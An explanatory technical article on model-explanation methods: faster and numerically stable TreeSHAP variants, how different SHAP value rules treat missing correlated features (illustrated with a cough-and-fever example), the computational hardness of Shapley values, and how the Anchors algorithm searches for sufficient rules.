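QuadraSHAP, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, calculates a bound on the error in advance and uses it to choose enough points to meet the user's tolerance. In an artificial example with 300 features that each multiply the output by ten, 27 points were enough to keep the error below one millionth, while the bound gave 33. The method also works for other models that are sums of products with one factor per feature. For a survival model with 396,065 features, setting the tolerance to one millionth cut the time per explanation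 from 311 seconds to 0.36 seconds on a GPU.

The table compares the methods for path-dependent SHAP. It also includes Linear TreeSHAP (Yu and colleagues, 2022), which stores TreeSHAP's polynomial as values at several points instead of as coefficients. As before, *d* is the largest number of different features on any route.

| Method | Time per prediction | Preparation and memory | Main weakness |
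|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | *TLD*² | Little | Slow for deep trees |
| Fast TreeSHAP v1 | *TLD*², with fewer steps | Little | Modest gain |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | *TLD* | Up to 2^*D* patterns per leaf | Impractical for deep trees |
| GPUTreeShap | *TLD*², in parallel | Groups routes to fill the GPU | Depth limit of 32 |
| Linear TreeSHAP | *TLD* | About *D*² + *L* numbers per tree | Large rounding errors |
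| Woodelf | *TLD* | Up to 3^*D* pattern pairs | Impractical for deep trees, poor value for few rows |
| TreeGrad-Shap | *TLd*/2 | About *L* numbers per tree | Slows down as *d* grows |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | *TL*, with eight points | Eight numbers per level | No guarantee when *d* exceeds 16 |
| QuadraSHAP | Grows with the number of points, at most *d*/2 | Calculates the error bound first | Bound doesn't cover rounding errors |

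### How much faster in practice?

Quadrature-TreeSHAP computed Shapley values 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84, across 12 XGBoost models. These were a small, a large and a deep, uneven model for each of four datasets. The smallest gain was on a small house-price model that took about 3 milliseconds with either method. The largest was on the deepest clothing model, where the time for 1,000 pictures fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8. On a GPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeShap, which couldn't run the deepest model.

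The gains were larger for interactions between pairs of features, at 3.8 to 58 times on an ordinary processor. On a GPU, however, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was slower than GPUTreeShap on three of the 11 models that both could run. It took 0.159 seconds to GPUTreeShap's 0.068 on a large model of forest cover, and 4.0 seconds to 1.8 on the small clothing model. On a small forest-cover model, it was slower by only a millisecond. For interactions among six features, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was about 1,200 times as fast as an earlier method, TreeSHAP-IQ, but that comparison used Python versions of both and a single row.

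XGBoost has used Quadrature-TreeSHAP since version 3.3.0. Its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, give speed and numerical stability as the reasons. Mohammadi and colleagues confirmed that version 3.4.1, from August 2026, still uses it on GPUs. The SHAP package passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so SHAP users get the new method for these calculations by updating XGBoost.

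### Rounding errors

An algebraically exact method can still give wrong answers on a computer, which keeps only about 16 significant digits in double precision and seven in single precision. The danger is *cancellation*, where subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. With seven digits, 1,000,000.3 is rounded to 1,000,000, so subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0 instead of 0.3.

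UNWIND removes a feature from the totals by subtraction. Subtracting 1/12 from 1/6 in Model B was harmless, but long routes are riskier. For example, dividing (1 + *y*)^50 by (1 + *y*) should give a polynomial whose last coefficient is 1. Working up from the first coefficient involves subtracting numbers as large as 1.3 × 10^14, which double precision can store with an error of nearly 0.01, and that error carries through to the last coefficient. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* attributes TreeSHAP's instability to this kind of cancellation. Quadrature avoids it because every factor in the integral lies between 0 and 1 and all the weights are positive, so there are no huge terms to cancel.

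Linear TreeSHAP also stores values at fixed points, but it converts them back using a matrix inverse that magnifies errors. Li and colleagues found that the possible magnification exceeded 100,000 times at depth 20 and grows exponentially with depth. In their tests, Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to 10^15 times TreeGrad-Shap's.

The usual way to measure the damage is to check local accuracy, because any gap between the sum and the prediction is numerical error:

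$$\text{error}=\Bigl|\,\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i-f(x)\Bigr|.$$

On the clothing data, this gap showed that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of about 32, while quadrature with eight points stayed accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues found far larger errors in random forests that classify texts. On the four forests with trees up to 100 levels deep, TreeSHAP and both versions of Fast TreeSHAP missed the prediction by about a billion, and Linear TreeSHAP missed it by at least 10¹⁸⁶. QuadraSHAP missed it by at most 10⁻¹³ and was also the fastest method they tested.

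Checking the sum makes errors like these obvious, but smaller errors can do harm and be harder to notice. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues (2021) compared several Shapley implementations on a boosted-tree model of health survey data. The implementations gave different orders for the ten most important features, although algebraically their results should have been identical. Checking the sum may miss such errors because errors in different attributions can cancel, so comparing two independent implementations is a better test.

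The SHAP package has a built-in check of the sum, but a failed check doesn't always mean that the attributions are wrong. The release notes for version 0.47.1 list two fixes to the check itself, one for tolerances that were too tight and one for an integer overflow.

XGBoost's default depth is 6, so most of its users never came close to the depths where TreeSHAP becomes unreliable. The models most at risk are random forests without a depth limit, which the SHAP package explains with its own code. Updating XGBoost therefore won't help anyone who needs to explain a deep scikit-learn forest, and the SHAP package's release notes, up to the 0.53.0 release candidate, don't mention a switch to quadrature.

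## What do KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP assume about missing features?

KernelSHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Path-dependent TreeSHAP fills them in using the training counts in the tree. When features are correlated, these rules give different Shapley values, and computing the values more precisely won't reduce the difference. The difference didn't show in the earlier examples because cough and fever were independent in Model B's data, though they tend to occur together in real patients.

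### Three rules for missing features

Let *x* be the input to explain and *X* a random row of the data. *Conditional SHAP* averages the model's output over the rows that match the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

With only the cough known, this is the average output for patients who have a cough.

*Interventional SHAP* takes the missing values from a random row, whether or not that row matches the known values:

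$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where *S̄* is the set of missing features. With only the cough known, this means giving every patient in the data a cough, leaving their fever as it is, and averaging the outputs.

*Path-dependent SHAP* has no formula in terms of *f* alone, because it also needs the tree. The value of a leaf is its output. At a split on feature *j* that sends *n*_L of its *n* training examples left and *n*_R right, the value is

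$$v(S)=\begin{cases}v_{\text{branch of }x}(S) & \text{if } j\in S,\\[4pt] \dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v_L(S)+\dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v_R(S) & \text{if } j\notin S.\end{cases}$$

Some papers call conditional values "observational" and interventional values "marginal". All three rules agree when the features are independent.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but, according to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), used the interventional rule in practice as an approximation. KernelSHAP therefore computes interventional values. The original TreeSHAP was also meant to compute conditional values, but it computes path-dependent ones.

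For tree models, how the SHAP library treats missing features depends on whether the user supplies background data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gave "interventional" as the documented default at the time, but that variant needs background data. An example call in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* passes only the model and returns path-dependent values. Two analysts can therefore get different numbers for the same XGBoost model from the same library if only one of them supplies background data.

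### Cough and fever when they occur together

Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a cough and 10% have only a fever. Model B stays the same, but its average output rises from 25 to 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 37, so the attributions for the patient with both symptoms must add up to 90 − 37 = 53.

Half of all patients have a cough, and four in five of those also have a fever. Under the conditional rule, *v* is therefore 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 when only the cough is known and 0.8 × 90 = 72 when only the fever is known. The interventional rule ignores the link between the symptoms and uses the overall rate of one half for the missing symptom, so *v* is 50 when only the cough is known and 45 when only the fever is known, as before.

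The path-dependent values change with the order of the splits. Model B's tree splits on cough first. If only the cough is known, TreeSHAP follows the cough branch, where 80% of the training patients have a fever, and estimates an output of 74. If only the fever is known, it follows both branches of the cough split with equal weight and estimates 45.

Another tree could split on fever first and still give every patient the same output as Model B. In that tree, *v* is 50 for the cough and 72 for the fever.

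With two features, the Shapley value of the cough is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(v(\text{cough})-37)+(90-v(\text{fever}))\bigr],$$

and the formula for the fever swaps the two symptoms. The results are:

| Rule | *v*, cough known | *v*, fever known | Attribution of cough | Attribution of fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 74 | 72 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| Interventional | 50 | 45 | 29 | 24 |
| Path-dependent, cough first | 74 | 45 | 41 | 12 |
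| Path-dependent, fever first | 50 | 72 | 15.5 | 37.5 |

The conditional and interventional rules give attributions that differ by only 1.5 points per symptom. The two trees compute the same function, but their attributions differ by more than 25 points and rank the symptoms differently.

### Why the shape of the tree matters

In the cough-first tree, the fever split lies below the cough split and its counts cover only patients with a cough, so knowing that a patient has a cough changes the expected rate of fever. Knowing that a patient has a fever doesn't change the expected rate of cough, because the counts at the top cover everyone. TreeSHAP therefore uses the conditional value for cough, the top feature, and the interventional value for fever, and in this example that favours cough.

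Model A, which outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, shows the effect more clearly. The two symptoms are interchangeable in both the model and the correlated data, so a learning algorithm could equally well split on either one first. Yet path-dependent SHAP gives 36 points to the symptom at the top of the tree and 12 to the other. Both the conditional and the interventional rule give each symptom 24.

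Filom and colleagues built a similar example with two numerical features. Their two trees compute the same function and separate the training data almost equally well, so a learning algorithm could plausibly produce either. For 27% of inputs, the attributions rank the features in opposite orders for the two trees. Their formulas give these inputs attributions of about −0.49 and −0.25 with one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 with the other. This could matter in lending, where US law requires banks to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision.

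Path-dependent and interventional attributions generally differ, however large the training set is. Filom and colleagues prove that path-dependent attributions can involve ratios of the probabilities of reaching different leaves, while interventional ones are always weighted sums of probabilities. Path-dependent values don't converge to conditional values either. In an ensemble, trees with different split orders may cancel some of these differences, but this isn't guaranteed.

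The counts stored in a tree are often not enough to compute interventional values. Model B's tree puts all patients without a cough in one leaf, so it doesn't record how many of them have a fever, and the interventional rule needs the overall rate of fever. Background data provides the missing information, but a small sample adds error. The mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background rows, and Lundberg and colleagues used only 200 in their experiments.

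CatBoost's trees are an exception because every split on a given level tests the same feature against the same threshold, so the leaves form a complete grid. For Model B, such a tree would have a separate leaf for each of the four kinds of patient. Filom and colleagues derived a formula that computes interventional values from the number of training examples in each leaf, and these counts cover the whole training set. After some preparation, the time per prediction grows only with the number of trees and their depth.

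For other trees, the faster algorithms described earlier can handle millions of background rows in minutes, at least when the trees are shallow, so speed is a much weaker reason to use path-dependent values than it was in 2018.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers also disagree about whether the conditional or the interventional rule is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend the interventional rule on causal grounds. Anyone who probes a model sets its inputs directly, and setting the cough input to "yes" does not change the fever input. In their view, KernelSHAP's shortcut, which was meant to approximate the conditional rule, is itself the right rule.

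Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) proposed a related requirement called *Dummy*: if changing a feature never changes the model's output, its attribution must be zero. Conditional SHAP can violate it. Suppose a model outputs 100 for patients with a cough and 0 for everyone else. In the correlated data, knowing only that a patient has a fever raises the expected output from 50 to 80, because most patients with a fever also have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, conditional SHAP gives 35 points to the cough and 15 to the fever, even though the model doesn't use fever. Interventional SHAP gives all 50 points to the cough.

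Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP gave BMI a score of zero, but conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit because BMI is correlated with the features in the model. The other features' scores fell as a result. Conditional attributions can therefore change when an analyst adds a feature to the explanation, even if the model stays the same.

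Some researchers consider this an advantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement a debate about "indirect influence". If a lender removes a sensitive feature but the model can infer it from the others, conditional SHAP may still give that feature credit, while interventional SHAP always gives it zero. Conditional SHAP could therefore help detect discrimination. But a non-zero score doesn't prove that the model uses other features as a stand-in for the sensitive one. The fever got 15 points only because it often accompanies a cough. Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations directly is another way to look for stand-ins.

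#### The problem of unrealistic inputs

Interventional SHAP, by contrast, fills in one person's missing features with values from another, and the resulting combination may be impossible. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but these outputs still affect the attributions.

Suppose cough and fever always occurred together, with half of patients having both and half having neither. Interventional SHAP would give the cough 25 points and the fever 20. If Model B's output for a patient with only a cough were then changed from 10 to 50, the interventional attributions would change to 35 and 10. Every real prediction would stay the same, because no such patient exists. Conditional SHAP would give each symptom 22.5 points both before and after the change.

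Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. *Rational Shapley Values* argues that impossible inputs may not be a problem for someone who wants to reconstruct the model's decision boundary. Regulators may want to know how a model behaves on unusual inputs. But someone studying how the model works on real people shouldn't have to account for outputs that no real person would receive.

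*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) keeps the conditional definition and changes KernelSHAP to estimate it. Its methods draw the missing values from a multivariate normal distribution, a more flexible distribution called a Gaussian copula, or similar rows in the data. Other researchers have trained neural networks for the same purpose.

All of these methods need a second model, which describes how the features depend on each other. Averaging over matching rows soon fails because too few rows match. With 20 independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", a table of a million rows contains on average about one match for any particular combination. An error in the second model changes the attributions even if the original model is perfectly understood.

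#### Two experiments and what they compare

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their linear examples make the difference easy to calculate. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional attribution is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

One example model is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, where every feature averages 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3, regardless of how the features are correlated. If the features are normally distributed with equal variance, and only the last two are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. The correlation brings the attributions of the last two features closer together.

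To test the first goal, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

This result was almost guaranteed because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so replacing a feature with its average changes them by exactly its interventional attribution. The experiment confirms that interventional values describe the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed. It doesn't show what would happen to a real applicant, whose income, debts and number of accounts may all change together.

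For the second goal, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by average absolute attribution. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. A lasso tends to select only one gene from a correlated group, and conditional SHAP gives some credit to the others.

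Switching to an elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated features together, and applying interventional SHAP to it achieved similar accuracy. Training the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. This is a good solution for a scientist who can choose the model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) suggests showing both kinds of information by splitting each attribution into parts. The simplest version is to subtract the interventional values from the conditional ones. In the correlated example, the dependence between the symptoms lowers the cough's attribution by 1.5 points and raises the fever's by 1.5.

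Path-dependent SHAP fits neither category. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes it as roughly "true to the data" because the tree's counts reflect some of the correlations, but they reflect only those that the order of the splits happens to record. In the example, the path-dependent values from both the cough-first and the fever-first tree are much further from the conditional values than the interventional values are.

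#### Interventional doesn't mean causal

Despite its name, interventional SHAP describes interventions on the model's inputs. It doesn't describe the effects of treating a patient's fever. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, study a different value function,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr],$$

where *Y* is the outcome and *do* means setting the features in the real world and letting the consequences follow. This requires a causal graph that shows which features affect which others.

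If fever caused coughing and nothing else linked the two, giving someone a fever would raise their chance of a cough to 80%, but giving someone a cough would leave their chance of a fever at 50%. With Model B's output as *Y*, *v* is then 72 for the fever and 50 for the cough, so the attributions are 37.5 for the fever and 15.5 for the cough. These equal the path-dependent values for the tree that splits on fever first. If coughing caused fever instead, the causal attributions would match those of the cough-first tree. But a learning algorithm chooses the top split because it helps to predict the output, so the order of the splits isn't evidence of which symptom causes the other.

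Causal values can also take exponential time to compute. Setting a feature has no further effect if the other features in the coalition already block every route from it to the outcome, so many coalitions have the same value. Witter and colleagues compute exact attributions by evaluating each distinct case once. With *M* features that all affect the outcome, the number of cases ranges from *M* to 2^*M*, depending on the graph.

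### Which values can be computed quickly?

Assuming that features are independent has practical advantages. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) points out that most models learn to predict an output without learning how the inputs depend on each other. If the features are independent, one needs only the distribution of each feature by itself, and the calculation can also be much faster.

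When features are independent, computing Shapley values is provably as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. Half of the proof is simple. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. The other half uses a method for computing averages to find the attributions.

It works by changing how likely each feature is to have the patient's value. In the original data for Model B, where all four kinds of patient were equally common, set each symptom to "yes" with probability *q* and otherwise draw it at random. The average output is then

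$$25(1-q)^2+95q(1-q)+90q^2.$$

The 25 is *v* with nothing known, the 95 is the sum of *v* for each symptom alone (50 + 45), and the 90 is *v* with both known. Computing the average for three values of *q* gives three equations, which are enough to find all three numbers. To score one feature, the method does this twice for the other features, once with that feature set to the patient's value and once with it set to another value. With *M* features, it needs only about *M* averages each time, instead of going through all 2^*M* coalitions.

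The average output of a linear regression, a decision tree or a sum of trees is easy to compute, so its Shapley values are too. Surprisingly, this isn't true of logistic regression when the output is a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that its average output can be used to count the ways of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, and no fast method is known for that problem.

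The numbers 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6, and a logistic regression can output nearly 1 when the selected numbers add up to more than 3, and nearly 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible selections exceed 3, so the average output is about 3/8. By symmetry, another three fall below 3, so the remaining two, {3} and {1, 2}, must add up to exactly 3. With hundreds of large numbers, nobody knows how to compute this average exactly in polynomial time. The log odds of the same model are linear and easy to explain, so the choice between log odds and probabilities affects how long an explanation takes to compute as well as what it means.

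#### What correlation does to the cost

Correlations between features can make conditional SHAP values hard to compute, even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a model that returns the value of one feature. They used a *naive Bayes* distribution, in which the other features depend on that feature but are otherwise independent of each other. Computing the conditional Shapley values is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

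Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that exact conditional values are still hard to compute when a finite table of data replaces the distribution. Every coalition selects a different set of matching rows, and there are exponentially many coalitions. TreeSHAP is fast because it computes something other than exact conditional values, and no small correction could make it return them in polynomial time unless all those difficult problems also have fast solutions.

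The interventional rule avoids this difficulty for trees. It uses the same background rows for every coalition, so the row-by-row method described earlier works even when features are correlated.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared the rules for several kinds of model in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. The table summarises their results. "Fast" means polynomial time, and "hard" means that a polynomial-time method probably doesn't exist.

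| What the explanation covers | Independent features | Correlated features, interventional | Correlated features, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a tree or a sum of trees | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Linear regression | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Class chosen by a vote among trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The fast interventional results also hold for data from a *hidden Markov model*, which links the features through a chain of unobserved states and can represent many more kinds of correlation than a list of background rows. The computation therefore still takes polynomial time when a fitted distribution of this kind replaces the sample.

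The third row of the table differs from the first because a vote turns the trees' combined output into a single class, so the Shapley values are not sums over the individual trees. They are such sums for a forest that averages probabilities. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds a similar difference for models that add up a separate function of each feature. Computing exact SHAP values takes polynomial time when such a model predicts a number, if the averages of its functions are easy to compute, but is intractable when it predicts a class.

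For neural networks, computing exact SHAP values is hard even with a single background row. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) looks for easier cases among *binarized* networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, using the interventional rule. If the number of neurons per layer is limited, computing exact values takes polynomial time, even for deep networks. Wide networks can still be hard, even when they have few layers.

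The same paper shows that, with enough processors, the time needed to compute exact interventional values for trees, sums of trees and linear models grows only with a power of the logarithm of the model's size. The number of processors required grows polynomially, so this is mainly a theoretical result, but it shows that the calculation does not need a long chain of sequential steps.

Hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case. One can still compute all 1,024 coalitions for a network with ten features, or estimate interventional values by sampling.

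## How does Anchors find a rule that is sufficient for a prediction?

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule, such as "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". A reader who relies on LIME's positive weight for "not" would wrongly expect a positive prediction for a review containing "not good". The rule avoids this mistake because it applies only to reviews with both "not" and "bad". Anchors explains the "not good" review with a separate rule, in which "not" and "good" together lead to a negative prediction.

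KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP divide a number among the features. Anchors only checks whether the prediction stays the same, so it suits models that predict a class. Sarpong and Commey still include it as a borderline case in their survey of attribution methods because, like LIME, it tests the model on altered copies of the input.

### Rules, precision and coverage

A *predicate* is a condition on one feature, such as "has a cough" or "age between 28 and 37". A *rule* *A* joins one or more predicates with "and", and all of them must be true of the input *x*. Anchors draws altered copies *z* of the input from a perturbation distribution *D*. *A*(*z*) is 1 if a copy satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *D*(*z*|*A*) is the distribution of the copies that do. Ribeiro and colleagues then define

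$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr].$$

A rule's *precision* is the share of copies satisfying it that keep the original prediction. Its *coverage* is the share of all copies that satisfy it. A rule is an *anchor* if its precision is at least a threshold τ, usually 0.95.

Anchors can only estimate precision from a sample, so it can't be certain that a rule reaches τ. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore allow a small probability δ of error. Among the rules that pass, they want the one that applies most widely:

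$$\max_A\ \text{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\text{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Without the coverage term, a rule that lists every feature of the input would solve the problem. Its precision is perfect, but it is useless because it applies to almost no other input.

### Model B as a classifier

Suppose a clinic classes a patient as high-risk when Model B's score is at least 50. The patient with both symptoms scores 90 and is high-risk, while the other three kinds of patient score 10, 0 and 0. With all four kinds equally likely, there are four possible rules for this patient:

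| Rule | Scores of the copies it covers | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 90, 10, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cough | 90, 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fever | 90, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cough and fever | 90 | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule reaches 0.95, so the anchor is "cough and fever". If the clinic accepted a precision of 0.5, either symptom alone would be enough and the coverage would double. *ReasonX* (2026) reports the same trade-off for Anchors over 100 test cases, where a higher required precision led to longer rules with lower coverage.

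The low-risk patients get shorter rules. For a patient with only a cough, the anchor is "no fever", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. For a patient with only a fever, it is "no cough". For a patient with neither symptom, both rules work equally well.

Anchors gives the same rules for Model A, where again only patients with both symptoms score at least 50. SHAP does distinguish the two models, since it gives the cough more credit in Model B.

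Adding a predicate to a rule never raises its coverage, but it can raise or lower its precision. For the patient with only a cough, the rule with no predicates has a precision of 0.75, because three of the four kinds of patient are low-risk. Adding "cough" lowers the precision to 0.5.

### Why Anchors doesn't look for the best rule exactly

Researchers call a rule a *sufficient reason* or an *abductive explanation* if its conditions guarantee the prediction, as those of "cough and fever" do. Koriche and Bounia (2026) note in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that such explanations are often too long to be practical, since people can keep only about four or five interacting variables in mind. Accepting a precision of 95% allows shorter rules.

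Rules that are sufficient for a prediction are hard to find. With one possible predicate per feature, an input with *M* features has 2^*M* rules. Deciding whether any rule with at most *k* predicates reaches a given precision is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, according to Koriche and Bounia's survey of earlier results. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a rule reasonably close to the shortest possible length. By contrast, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the same tree in polynomial time. Because finding the shortest rule is so hard, Anchors examines only a small part of the possible rules.

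### The search

Anchors builds rules from the bottom up, while keeping a *beam* of up to *B* promising rules:

1. Start with the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every copy.
2. Extend each rule in the beam by one predicate, in every possible way, to get a list of candidates.
3. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
4. Run the model on altered copies to find the *B* remaining candidates with the highest precision. These form the new beam.
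5. Keep sampling for each rule in the beam until it is clear whether its precision reaches τ. If one passes and has more coverage than the best anchor so far, it becomes the best anchor.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when no candidates remain.

Step 3 is safe because adding a condition to a rule never increases its coverage. Once Anchors has found an anchor that covers a quarter of the copies, it can ignore a candidate that covers a fifth, along with every extension of that candidate.

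For the patient with both symptoms, the first round has two candidates, "cough" and "fever". Neither passes, but a beam of ten has room to keep both. The second round has one candidate, "cough and fever", which passes. No symptoms are left to add, so the search ends.

The savings grow with the number of features. With 30 features, there are more than a billion possible rules. A beam of ten considers at most 30 candidates in the first round, 290 in the second, 280 in the third and 270 in the fourth, for a total of 870 candidates with up to four predicates.

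The search can also end before the first round. Seldon's Alibi library, a widely used implementation, first tests the empty rule, which has no conditions. If 97% of all patients were low-risk, a low-risk prediction would almost always stay the same however the patient's features were changed, and the anchor would be empty. Seldon notes that this can be typical of very imbalanced datasets. An empty anchor means that no particular feature is needed to keep the prediction the same.

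### Choosing candidates with few model calls

Running the model on the same large number of copies for every candidate in step 4 would waste calls on obviously poor rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each candidate rule is one machine, or *arm*. Pulling the arm means drawing a copy that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The payout is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the average payout is the rule's precision.

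For this, Anchors uses the KL-LUCB algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In each round, it separates the *B* candidates with the highest estimates from the rest, then takes more samples only for the two most likely to be in the wrong group. These are the candidate in the top group with the lowest lower bound and the candidate outside it with the highest upper bound.

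Sampling stops when the outsider's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the insider's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the least precise rule in the chosen group is then at most ε worse than the least precise rule in the true top *B*. Without the tolerance, Anchors could go on sampling indefinitely when rules are equally precise. This could happen if the beam had room for only one rule and Anchors had to choose between "cough" and "fever", which both have a precision of 0.5.

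An alternative strategy, called *racing*, samples all surviving candidates equally and drops each one when it is clearly not among the best. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan found strong evidence that concentrating samples on the critical candidates works better.

The "KL" in the name stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines the confidence intervals. If a share *p̂* of *n* copies kept the prediction, the interval contains every possible precision *q* for which

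$$n\left[\hat p\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta.$$

The bracket measures how badly a true precision of *q* fits the observed share. The limit β is larger when δ is smaller, and in the bandit stage it also grows slowly with the number of candidates and sampling steps.

To check a single rule against τ, one can set β to ln(1/δ). If all *n* copies kept the prediction, the lower end of the interval is then δ^(1/*n*). With δ = 0.05, this first exceeds 0.95 when *n* is 59. A direct calculation agrees, since a rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would have less than a 5% chance of keeping the prediction on 59 copies in a row.

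In the 2016 version of Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues used Hoeffding bounds instead of KL intervals. The width of Hoeffding bounds depends only on the number of samples, so the same check would take 600 copies. KL intervals are narrowest for shares close to 0 or 1, and good anchors have a precision close to 1.

Seldon's code is less strict than the definition. It accepts a rule if the rule's estimated precision is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05, so by default a lower bound just above 0.90 is enough.

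### Why keep ten rules instead of one?

The 2016 version kept only the best rule at each step and looked for the shortest anchor. Such a *greedy* search can't undo a bad choice, even with exact precision values.

Suppose a model flags patients if two test results agree, or if they have a rash, a headache and a sore throat. The five features are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". For a patient with "yes" on all five, the best anchor is "yes on both tests", with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. But each test alone has a precision of only 0.56, compared with 0.63 for each symptom, so a greedy search starts with a symptom. Adding a second symptom raises the precision to 0.75, while adding a test wouldn't raise it at all. The search therefore ends with the three-symptom rule, which also has a precision of 1 but a coverage of only 1/8. A beam search that keeps ten candidates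 retains all five features after the first round and finds the two-test rule in the second.

In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used the beam and left the effect of the settings for future work. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, the reference page for tables, lists different defaults:

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Seldon's default |
|---|---|---|
| Required precision τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
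| Beam width *B* | 10 | 1 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Error probability δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Seldon's default beam width is one, so the search is greedy unless users change the setting. Its parameter names can also cause confusion, because `tau` is the tolerance ε and `threshold` is the required precision.

### Making the altered copies

A rule's precision and coverage depend on how Anchors makes the copies, and the method is different for tables, text and images.

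#### Tables

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features named in the rule fixed and copy all the others from one random row of a validation dataset. This preserves the correlations among the copied features but not their correlations with the fixed ones. Interventional SHAP fills in missing features in much the same way.

The difference shows in the correlated version of the cough-and-fever data, where 50% of all patients have a fever but 80% of those with a cough do. If we give a random patient a cough, the chance of a fever stays at 50%, so the rule "cough" has a precision of 0.5. But among patients who really have a cough, 80% are high-risk. If *D* is the distribution of real patients, the precision formula gives 0.8, because *D*(*z*|*A*) then includes only real patients who satisfy the rule.

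Numerical features have to be grouped into bins before they can appear in a rule, and Seldon splits each feature at its quartiles by default. The bins limit what a rule can express. If a model predicts an infection for temperatures above 38°C and one bin runs from 37.5 to 38.5°C, even a rule that names every feature may fall short of 95% precision, because the bin contains temperatures on both sides of the cutoff. Seldon's code then logs a warning and returns the most precise rule it has found, so users need to check the reported precision to see whether the rule is an anchor.

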